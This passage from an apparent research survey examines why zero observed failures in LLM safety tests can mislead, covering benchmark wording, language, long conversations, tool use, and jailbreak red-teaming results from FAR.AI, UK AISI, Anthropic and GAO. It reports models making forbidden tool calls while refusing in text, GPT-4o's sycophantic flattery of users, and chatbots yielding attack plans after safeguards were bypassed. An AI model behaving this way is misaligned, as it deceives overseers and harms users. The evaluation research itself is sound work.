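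*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior from a model's replies alone, so its method could be used on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, searches among similar prompts, and repeats. The overall probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so five stages that each keep a tenth would reach one in 100,000. For these two models, the paper measured excessively long replies. Length suits the method because it varies by degree, whereas many safety tests record only whether the model refused.

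### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

The test may also have missed whole types of failure. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, approximates the probability that the next failure will be of a new type. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 replies in the invented benchmark are failures, and an evaluator who sorts them by type finds 12 that are the only one of their type. The estimate is then 12/200, or 6%. The reasoning is that if we set aside one of the 200 failures at random, there is a 12 in 200 chance that its type does not appear among the other 199.

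The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error after N observations is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N). For 200 failures and 95% confidence, this bound is 36 percentage points. Typical errors are smaller, but the bound doesn't fall below four points until there are well over ten thousand failures.

The 6% is the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. Only 5% of the replies were failures, so the chance that the next reply contains a new type of failure is about 0.3%. That figure covers all unseen types together, including privacy violations, and the formula can't estimate them separately. Applied to the privacy category alone, it gives zero divided by zero because no failures were observed there.

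Software testers can estimate an upper bound on the chance of finding a bug before they have found one. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs for another program to expose bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats the behaviours that these inputs trigger, such as different paths through the code, as species, and counts the harmless ones too. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the first bug would be a new species, so the chance of finding any new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a bug. Böhme checked the estimates on six open-source programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing. They became more accurate as the inputs accumulated, even though the fuzzer based new inputs on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of random sampling.

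An evaluator could try the same with the 400 clean privacy replies by sorting them into types. But types of reply are much harder to define than paths through a program's code, and the result would depend heavily on the definition. If every differently worded reply counted as its own type, nearly all types would appear once and the estimate would be close to 100%.

### Inputs the test could not have drawn

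All of these methods extrapolate only to inputs that the test could have sampled. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Böhme's estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. Even an accurate forecast from prompts that never invite the harm therefore does not apply to prompts that do.

One response, suggested by Wu and Hilton, is to use a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability, so that any failure could be sampled. But the resulting estimate would not be the rate at which users encounter the failure. Eshra and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, which depend on how they generated the random prompts.

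In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next reply. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mostly because the simulated setting differed from the real one.

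This method still relies on counting failures, so it can miss rare ones. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They warn that even this would miss failures that arise from a new model's new abilities if the old conversations never use those abilities. For example, if a chatbot gains a tool for searching address records, people may start making requests that no earlier user had reason to make.

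## How can the questions keep a harm from appearing?

Users will send a chatbot requests that no test contained, and a test with no failures is not evidence about those requests without a further assumption. In Kaur's extreme example, a model fails on every prompt of one kind and on no others. If such prompts make up almost none of the test but almost all of real use, the test will usually show no failures even though the model will fail on nearly every real request.

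To extend the test's upper bound to real use, an evaluator has to add a linking assumption, a claim about how test prompts relate to real ones. For example, the evaluator might assume that no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. The failure rate in real use is then at most ten times the rate on test prompts. A run of 520 test prompts with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% for the test, and so 5.7% for real use. But if the test leaves out a kind of prompt that occurs in real use, no multiple is large enough, and the test gives no upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

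An evaluator could instead assume that the model fails at least as often on test prompts as on users' prompts. The bound from the test would then apply to real use without adjustment. Most faults in question design make this assumption doubtful, because they leave the test prompts easier to handle safely than the requests that cause harm.

### Do test prompts need to resemble real ones?

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another popular set of harmful requests, with 9,089 prompts that people had sent to chatbots in ordinary use. On a measure based on shared words, where identical prompts score 1, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the users' prompts. A measure based on meaning gave nearly the same figures.

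The gap is unsurprising, because questions on any one subject, such as cookery, would resemble each other more than they resembled general conversation. Kaur also warns that a deployed model receives attacks as well as ordinary traffic, so a benchmark could be far from everyday use but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

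There is good evidence that the most popular benchmarks are less demanding than a real attack. This weakens the defense that a safety test need not resemble ordinary use, just as a crash test need not resemble ordinary driving, because that defense is fair only if the test is at least as demanding as a real attack.

### Wording that gives the request away

Many of the harmful requests that developers train models to refuse contain telltale words. A test full of the same words may measure little more than whether a model recognises them. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on phrases such as "without getting caught", which even unskilled criminals rarely use. They had a language model remove such wording from each request while keeping its aim, and tested ten models on both versions. They then repeated the experiment with StrongREJECT,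 a benchmark they had not used to develop the method.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) changed the style of the requests instead. It rewrote AILuminate prompts in five literary and scholarly styles and tested 31 models.

| Source of the prompts | Average failure rate, original wording | Average failure rate, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
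| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |
| AILuminate | 3.8% | 55.1% |

The exact rates are uncertain because a rewritten request can drift from the original, and the reply may be less useful to a criminal. Both teams relied mainly on language models to judge this. But the increases are very large, and Galisai and colleagues found them across the hazard categories, so one unusual category doesn't explain them.

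The rewriting also seems to have reversed which of two developers, Anthropic and MiniMax, looked safer. Anthropic's models had the lowest failure rate on the rewritten prompts, at 17%, and MiniMax's were next at 29%. These rates were 14 and 28.9 points higher than on the original prompts, which implies that Anthropic's models had originally failed on almost 3% of prompts and MiniMax's on well under 1%.

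A vague request is hard to score because a helpful answer to it may be proper, so benchmark writers have a reason to make harmful intent obvious. If someone asks how to get a gun for a mass shooting, deleting the stated purpose leaves an ordinary question about getting a gun. For *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately wrote prompts whose risky intention would be clear to a human reader.

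That example comes from Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the safety research organisation FAR.AI. They looked for requests that would be harmful even without a stated purpose. They wrote 180 technical requests for information with little legitimate use, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, and had outside experts review them. They also assembled 180 less technical requests with a plainly harmful purpose in the same five areas. They sent every request ten times to each of four leading models without any jailbreak, and counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of its ten replies.

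None of the four models complied with any of the openly harmful requests. On the technical requests, Claude Fable 5 again had no failures, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one each, and Grok 4.5 had 15, including seven on the 36 radiological and nuclear requests. An evaluator who used only the openly harmful set would have reported zero failures for every model in all five categories. However, the two sets differ in what is requested as well as in wording, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

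Stock phrases also make the prompts repetitive. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-copies of others in the set, using a similarity threshold of 0.95. A run with no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on 520 independent prompts.

### Tests in one language

In 2023, how often GPT-4 failed safety tests depended heavily on the language of the prompt. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment from that year in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages that are rare in training data. Translation raised the share of prompts that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

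Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, found a smaller gap between languages in a newer model. Gaikwad sent 75 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The English requests produced no unsafe replies, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.9%. The translations produced 35 unsafe replies in 375 (9.3%), and the rate in each language was above 3.9%. The English bound therefore did not hold for the same requests in other languages.

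These rates are rough because a small automatic classifier labelled the replies and no native speaker checked them. Some apparent failures may be errors in translation or labelling. On the other hand, machine translation strips out slang, local euphemisms and political references, which could make the translated requests easier to refuse than requests written by a native speaker.

A change of language can also hide a harm. Gaikwad's original sample included 25 requests that tested for copyright violations, but Gaikwad left these requests out of the results. The model would reproduce song lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so a low violation rate in Yoruba would have reflected a lack of ability.

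Language now appears to matter much less for the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an earlier multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 replies in ten languages. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, failure rates in languages with little training data were within 1% of those in languages with plentiful data. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that every model tested failed least often in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any individual model. Only a DeepSeek model had failure rates above 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The choice of English could therefore plausibly explain a zero from a small open model, but it is a weaker explanation for a zero from the best commercial models.

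### Harms that take a conversation

Many benchmarks score one reply to one question, but real users can keep asking. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request.

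In four of the six combinations of model and request, every first reply was safe. By the sixth reply, 39% to 57% of replies in those combinations were unsafe, and by the fifty-first, 56% to 78% were. A single-question test would have recorded no failures in any of the four.

Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. As evidence, they report that the simulated user's messages were more often rated safe late in the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. But a classifier can miss the aim of an indirectly worded message, so the later messages may not have been as harmless as their ratings suggest. The study also covers only two requests, and because the simulated user responded to each answer, it tests the effect of adaptive questioning as well as conversation length.

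Some harms build up without any single bad reply. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes chatbots that gradually offer too much reassurance in mental-health conversations or take on a role resembling a clinician's. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot can amplify delusion-related language, and argues that individually benign replies can add up to a pattern of reinforcement. A longer test won't detect these harms if the judge scores each reply separately. The judge would need to read the whole conversation, and the harm category would need a definition that applies to whole conversations.

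### Harms that take an action

A model without tools can't make a bank transfer or open a patient's file, so a text-only test will never record either. A model that refuses such a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of each harmful request, with and without tools. Among the requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

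The prompts named the tools in the versions with tools but not in the chat versions, so the comparison combines the effect of having tools with the effect of different wording.

Command R's low figure is also less reassuring than it seems. The model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. A model that almost never used its tools could score zero on such a test without being better at telling forbidden actions from permitted ones.

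The mismatch between words and actions can occur within a single exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave simulated workplace tools to six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes refused a request in their final message after making the forbidden tool call. They did so 219 times even when instructed to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. A test that scored only the final message would have counted all of these cases as safe.

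Cartagena and Teixeira defined forbidden calls strictly. In four of the six fields they covered, any use of a tool that reads sensitive data counted, so a model could fail by looking up a record even if it then declined to share it. Looking up a record is less serious than leaking it, but opening a confidential file can itself violate privacy.

### Direct questions about covert behaviour

A test for discrimination might ask a model whether women make worse managers than men. Training that aligns models with human values suppresses overt stereotypes, as *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* notes, so a modern model will probably say no. The model may still treat men and women differently when nobody has raised the subject of bias.

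Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested for this with a version of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study people's associations without asking for their opinions. Jessica (2024), in the statistics blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, reproduces one of the prompts, in which the model must write "Julia" or "Ben" after each word in a list that includes "home", "marriage" and "management". The models tended to associate women with the home and men with the office, and "black" with negative words.

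A word association doesn't harm anybody, and a model that has to put a name next to "management" may only be repeating a common pattern in its training text. Bai and colleagues therefore also gave the models related decisions to make, and the associations predicted the models' choices. The study's preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), also reports that GPT-4 showed no bias on three leading bias benchmarks but did show it on the new measures. The zeros on those benchmarks were accurate, but the benchmarks tested for something narrower than most readers would have assumed.

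Other researchers have found the same split. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports prejudice against a dialect, a covert form of racism, whereas earlier research had concentrated on overt racism. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites more recent work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that explicit and implicit biases in language models often diverge, and that techniques for removing explicit bias may not remove implicit bias. If so, a developer who trains a model until it passes the explicit test could get zero observed failures without changing how the model makes decisions.

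### Public questions and filtered ones

Many benchmarks are public, so a developer may train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The model can then do well on those questions but badly on similar ones it has never seen.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for this effect in ten guardrail models rather than chat models. Guardrail models classify prompts as harmful or harmless so that a service can block the harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts. All ten models did worse on the new prompts, although the accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

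Young suspects that the classifiers had trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts were also of a different kind. About half presented a harmful request as research or business, and a classifier trained on neither set might be less accurate on those. An evaluator could tell the two explanations apart by writing new prompts that match the public ones in subject and style. If accuracy fell on those too, memorisation would be the more likely cause.

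Test designers can also make a test easier by deleting questions. Kaur describes a Chinese-language version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, whose makers removed items with highly sensitive keywords because commercial services would have blocked them. If models know least about those topics, the shortened test overstates their knowledge. In a test of refusals, the same filter could make the test harder, because sensitive keywords make a request easier to recognise and refuse. Zero failures on the remaining questions is no evidence about how models would respond to the deleted ones.

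Sometimes a question is in the test but never reaches the model. In Timm and colleagues' runs without jailbreaks, Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 requests because Anthropic's service blocked every attempt before the model could reply. As with the empty replies in Franco's study, users are safe, but the result doesn't show what the model would do if an attacker got past the filter. Grok 4.5's zeros on the openly harmful cyber and explosives requests are better evidence about the model itself, because its service blocked none of those requests in advance.

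### Categories that nobody included

A harm that no category covers is missing from the results rather than recorded as zero failures, and a reader who sees good results everywhere else may not notice the omission.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

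OpenAI believes several changes together caused the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems, so the company knew about the harm but had not made it a category.

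Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had been using the model without a fixed list of harms to check, which may be why they noticed something that the formal evaluations did not detect.

Published benchmarks have had similar gaps. Zeng and colleagues compiled a list of 45 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, then checked three leading 2024 benchmarks against it. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covered 32 of the categories, HEx-PHI covered 23, and HarmBench covered 12. At least eight categories were missing from all three, including discrimination, deterring people from voting or other democratic participation, and automated decision-making.

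Some of the missing categories were harmful in practice. When Zeng and colleagues asked 22 models to decide whether applicants with given finances should get a loan, most of the models decided without warning against relying on the answer.

Gaikwad argues that more thorough searching doesn't solve this problem, because an automated attacker looks only for the harms on its list. He compares this to cryptography, where for about two decades academics judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics. Criminals had exploited faulty implementations and careless procedures, which the cryptographers had not been testing. Gaikwad proposes involving evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers'. He accepts that he would be wrong if automated attackers with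 an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do.

### Asking models whether the questions are harmful

Timm and colleagues used a check that can detect one of these faults, questions that never invite the harm. They asked each of the four models whether a responsible assistant should refuse each of their 360 test requests. The models rated the requests harmful in 1,439 of 1,440 cases. An evaluator who finds no privacy failures could run the same check on the privacy questions. If the models rated most of them harmless, the absence of failures would probably mean only that the questions had not asked for anything harmful.

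A weakness of the check is that Timm and colleagues counted any blocked or refused rating as "harmful". Anthropic's service had blocked all the same requests when the team sent them to Claude Fable 5 directly, so that model's perfect score may partly reflect the service's filter.

A perfect score also doesn't rule out the opposite fault, wording so openly malicious that any model would recognise it. Evaluators can check for this by comparing experts' ratings of the requests with the model's. Requests that experts rate as harmful but the model rates as harmless are especially useful because the model has little reason to refuse them, and a test without any may be too easy.

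Even when a model recognises that a request is harmful, it may not refuse. Grok 4.5 rated all 36 technical radiological and nuclear requests as harmful, yet complied with seven of them when Timm and colleagues simply asked.

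## Do stronger attempts turn zeros into failures?

Most leading models refuse most direct harmful requests. If every model refuses in one category, the obvious next step is to try harder. An attacker can reword a refused request, revise it based on the model's response, or spend days looking for a weakness in the safeguards. Several groups have tried this on models and safeguards that had no failures in an earlier or simpler test, and found failures in some cases but not others.

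### Three zeros under a second method

Franco first posted *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* in June 2026 and later extended it to a third model. Across all ten categories, Fable 5 failed 33 times in 7,826 attempts (0.42%) under persuasion, which reworded each request once, and 393 times (5.02%) under tree search. Thirteen of those 393 failures were in the three categories where persuasion had produced none.

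| Category | Requests (approx.) | Fable 5, persuasion | 95% upper bound from that zero | Fable 5, tree search | Fable 5.1, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 500 | 0 | 0.6% | 6 (1.2%) | 5 (1.0%) |
| Cybersecurity | 730 | 0 | 0.4% | 4 (0.6%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Intellectual property | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 3 (1.0%) | 16 (5.3%) |

The category sizes follow from the published counts and percentages, and the upper bounds come from the usual formula for zero observed failures. Under tree search, Fable 5's privacy rate was twice the upper bound from persuasion. Its cybersecurity rate was also above the bound, and its intellectual property rate was about equal to it. The bounds were calculated correctly, but they apply only to one rewording by the persuasion attacker, and tree search is a different test.

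Tree search produced three intellectual property failures and the other method produced none, which is a small difference. If the two methods worked equally well, all three failures would come from tree search one time in eight. But across all ten categories, tree search produced 393 failures and the other method produced 33, so tree search was almost certainly the stronger method against this model.

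Some of tree search's advantage may come from the number of tries. Franco counts a whole search as one attempt, but a search could go three rounds deep and keep up to four promising wordings at a time. If each persuasive rewording had an independent 0.42% chance of success, at least one of twelve would succeed about 5% of the time, which is roughly tree search's rate. The kind of attempt clearly matters too. Franco made six times as many attempts with fixed disguises as with tree search, and they produced only 17 failures from Fable 5.

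About half of tree search's successes against Fable 5 came in the first round, and few came in the third. An evaluator whose full search finds no failures would therefore probably learn more by trying a different method than by extending the search.

No method was the strongest in every category. Against Opus 4.8, repeatedly revising a single prompt produced 134 cybersecurity failures, compared with 83 for tree search. Against Fable 5.1, one-shot persuasion produced 160 failures on criminal and economic requests, while tree search produced 115. A category with zero failures under the method with the highest overall rate can therefore still have failures that a simpler method would find.

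One zero remained under both persuasion and tree search. Neither Fable model had a confirmed failure in exploit development, a subcategory of cybersecurity, while Opus 4.8 failed in 21.9% of its attempts there. This is good evidence that the Fable models differ from Opus 4.8, but weaker evidence about how low their failure rate is. The study's subcategories range from 28 to 599 requests, and observing no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 10% for the smallest and 0.5% for the largest. Franco ran the procedure that revises a single prompt only in part on Fable 5, but it also produced two cybersecurity failures, which may or may not have involved exploits.

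### The same test on the next release

Under one-shot persuasion, Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, failed on 597 of the 7,826 requests (7.63%), about 18 times as often as Fable 5. It had failures in all three categories where Fable 5 had none, and its failure rate for intellectual property was more than five times the upper bound for Fable 5. It did better than Fable 5 in child safety under tree search, with 41 failures compared with 76.

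Franco acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The original attacking model was no longer the strongest available by the second round, so Franco replaced it with a newer one. Part of the increase may come from the stronger attacking model.

Franco argues that a better attacker can't explain the whole change. It should have raised the failure rate by a similar amount under every method, but the rate rose 18-fold under persuasion and less than twofold under tree search (and much of that smaller rise disappears when unanswered prompts are excluded). It also should not have made the model look safer for children. The first argument is weaker because persuasion depends entirely on one rewording, so a better writer could help it far more than it would help tree search, which gets several attempts and feedback on each. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain.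 Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

Either explanation makes it risky for an evaluator to reuse an old zero. If Fable 5.1 is the weaker model, a zero doesn't carry over to the next release. If the attacker improved, a zero may no longer hold, even for the same model, once a better attacker comes out.

### Thousands of hours of human attempts

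Automated attacks take little effort to run, but people may think of approaches that no program tries. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two large tests with human attackers. The classifiers are separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, in this case for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in both tests looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to every question on a fixed list.

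The first test was a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find faults. The prize was up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions, but none found a universal jailbreak.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and opened a public demonstration in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated the total effort at about 3,700 hours, counting only the 339 participants who passed at least one question.

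The two results are compatible with equally strong defences, so they don't show that extra effort turned the zero into a failure. If a universal jailbreak turns up on average once in 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of work will produce none about 44% of the time. This calculation assumes the hours were independent, but they weren't, because participants learned as they went.

The demonstration also used a revised system and fewer questions, all on one subject. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the week, though in ordinary use it could have responded to the attacks as they came in.

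The zero in the first bounty refers only to universal jailbreaks. All 339 participants in the demonstration obtained at least one forbidden answer, so an evaluator who counted single answers would have recorded hundreds of failures.

In May 2025, Anthropic moved participants to a new bounty on a newer model, Claude Opus 4 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack, which took months to develop, had also beaten the first-generation classifiers.

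Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours uncovered one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in its second-generation system. Judged by hours alone, this zero is weaker evidence than the one from the first bounty. If the new system were no harder to break than the system in the demonstration, 1,700 hours would produce no universal jailbreak about 63% of the time. Better evidence of progress comes from a direct comparison, in which one component of the new system cut successful attempts by human attackers by more than half.

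The definition of a universal jailbreak became a political matter in June 2026, when the US government disabled Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak. It lifted the controls on 1 July, Forkast reports. Willison (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially "narrow, non-universal" and still maintained that nobody had found a universal one against Claude Mythos. Both positions could be accurate, because Anthropic was counting jailbreaks that work on nearly everything, while a narrow one may be enough for a particular attacker.

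### How long experts need

UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so reporting only whether a model has vulnerabilities would no longer distinguish one model from another. It also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts got the first to comply with requests about biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that the times measure only how long it took to get a model to comply, and that the answers may not be accurate or usable by a novice.

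The gains are concentrated in a few categories. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Companies have invested heavily in defending a small set of dangerous subjects, sometimes with extra monitoring models dedicated to those subjects. A zero for biological weapons is therefore poor evidence about how the same model handles fraud or harassment.

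UK AISI also found little connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. In data from a public competition, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a zero will hold in the next model just because that model is more capable.

In the spring of 2026, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The updates may have fixed the problem, but until somebody repeats the attack, the entry for the updated system should be left blank.

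### Four covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with well-known ways of getting around safeguards. Its attempts were closer to what a determined amateur might do than to the work of UK AISI's experts, who break safeguards professionally.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, states that safeguards triggered on all four chatbots, with the platforms refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got past them every time, and in under 12 hours each chatbot produced feasible information for an attack. Two of the resulting plans involved a bomb, and two involved an attack on the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

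An evaluator who had stopped when the safeguards first triggered might have recorded no failures for any of the four chatbots. The tests are therefore a useful warning about short evaluations, but they don't measure how often the safeguards fail. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) explains that the investigators ran the experiment once per chatbot, assigned the scenarios at random and did not disclose which chatbot gave which result. Each run was also a search lasting hours, so four successes out of four can't be compared with Franco's percentages or used to rank the products.

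How much danger the chatbots added is also uncertain. GAO says that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours, work that would otherwise take weeks or months. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards, so newer versions might do better.

### Small rates that can look like zeros

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the best source of recent failure rates for heavily defended categories. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions and uses them to collect attacks for its private benchmarks. The tracker's newest results, from November 2026, give the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

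| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

None of these rates is zero, but a small test could easily record no successful attacks. If each chemical weapons attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of succeeding, a test of 50 independent attempts will record no successes about half the time. Plainly worded requests would probably succeed even less often, because Gray Swan's attacks are designed to defeat safeguards.

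The company's public challenge in November had 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate was lowest against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%.

Only 1,179 of the participants broke any model. The other 3,329, nearly three quarters, found no failures in any model they tried. An evaluator who hired one participant at random would therefore most likely have found no failures. Even a random group of ten would have found none about one time in 20. Some of the unsuccessful participants may have given up after a few messages, so a paid and persistent team should do better. But a report that "red teamers found no failures" means little without their number, their skill and the time they spent.

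### Zeros that held

A model with zero observed failures will not necessarily fail under a stronger attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI sent four models plainly worded requests and also attacked them with a program that recombines known jailbreak components. They ran several hundred thousand prompts and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. They found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an attacker with their tools could find a universal one for under $300. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one this way, if it exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

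This zero is much stronger evidence than a zero on plain questions, because the same program broke two other models. The team still says the result is "not a certificate of safety". The team held back some known attacks, and its headline costs assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

GPT-5.6 illustrates how much a zero depends on who is attacking. OpenAI had spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for jailbreaks, according to Forkast. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing up to the launch in July 2026, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's safety documentation. Penligent stresses that the testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack. That same month, FAR.AI's program found no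 universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the same family. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but a simpler explanation is that skilled people with inside access found jailbreaks that FAR.AI's automated search could not find on its limited budget.

Published cases probably overstate how often retesting finds failures where earlier tests found none. A team that breaks a safeguard others thought secure has more reason to publish than a team that retests and also finds no failures.

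The differences in effort are evidence of robustness. FAR.AI's program spent $58 to find an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain, but more than 200 times as much was not enough to find one for the two strongest models. If weak testing were the only reason for zeros, a strong enough method should break every model at about the same cost. This price gap and UK AISI's jump from 10 minutes to seven hours show that safeguards can make a harm much harder to obtain without making it impossible.

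Jailbreaks can also make a model's harmful answers less useful to an attacker. Anthropic found that some of the jailbreaks that got past its classifiers cut a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. A count of failures treats these weaker answers the same as the model's best ones, so it can overstate the danger. Anthropic also found that the drop varied a good deal between jailbreaks, which suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

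The cost and time figures are limited because they measure the work of finding a jailbreak, which only the first attacker has to do. UK AISI's experts needed just 10 minutes for one model because someone had already published the weakness, and FAR.AI took components of some working jailbreaks from public forums and code repositories. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, an unchanged model can start failing the same day in a category with no observed failures, and will keep failing until the developer blocks the jailbreak.

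## Can the scoring miss harm that occurred?

A test can record zero failures even though an attack succeeded, if the judge marks the harmful reply as safe. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it catches. The usual upper bound on the failure rate after a run with zero recorded failures assumes a sensitivity of 100%. The judges that researchers have checked fall short of that, some slightly and others badly.

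### How a harmful reply ends up marked safe

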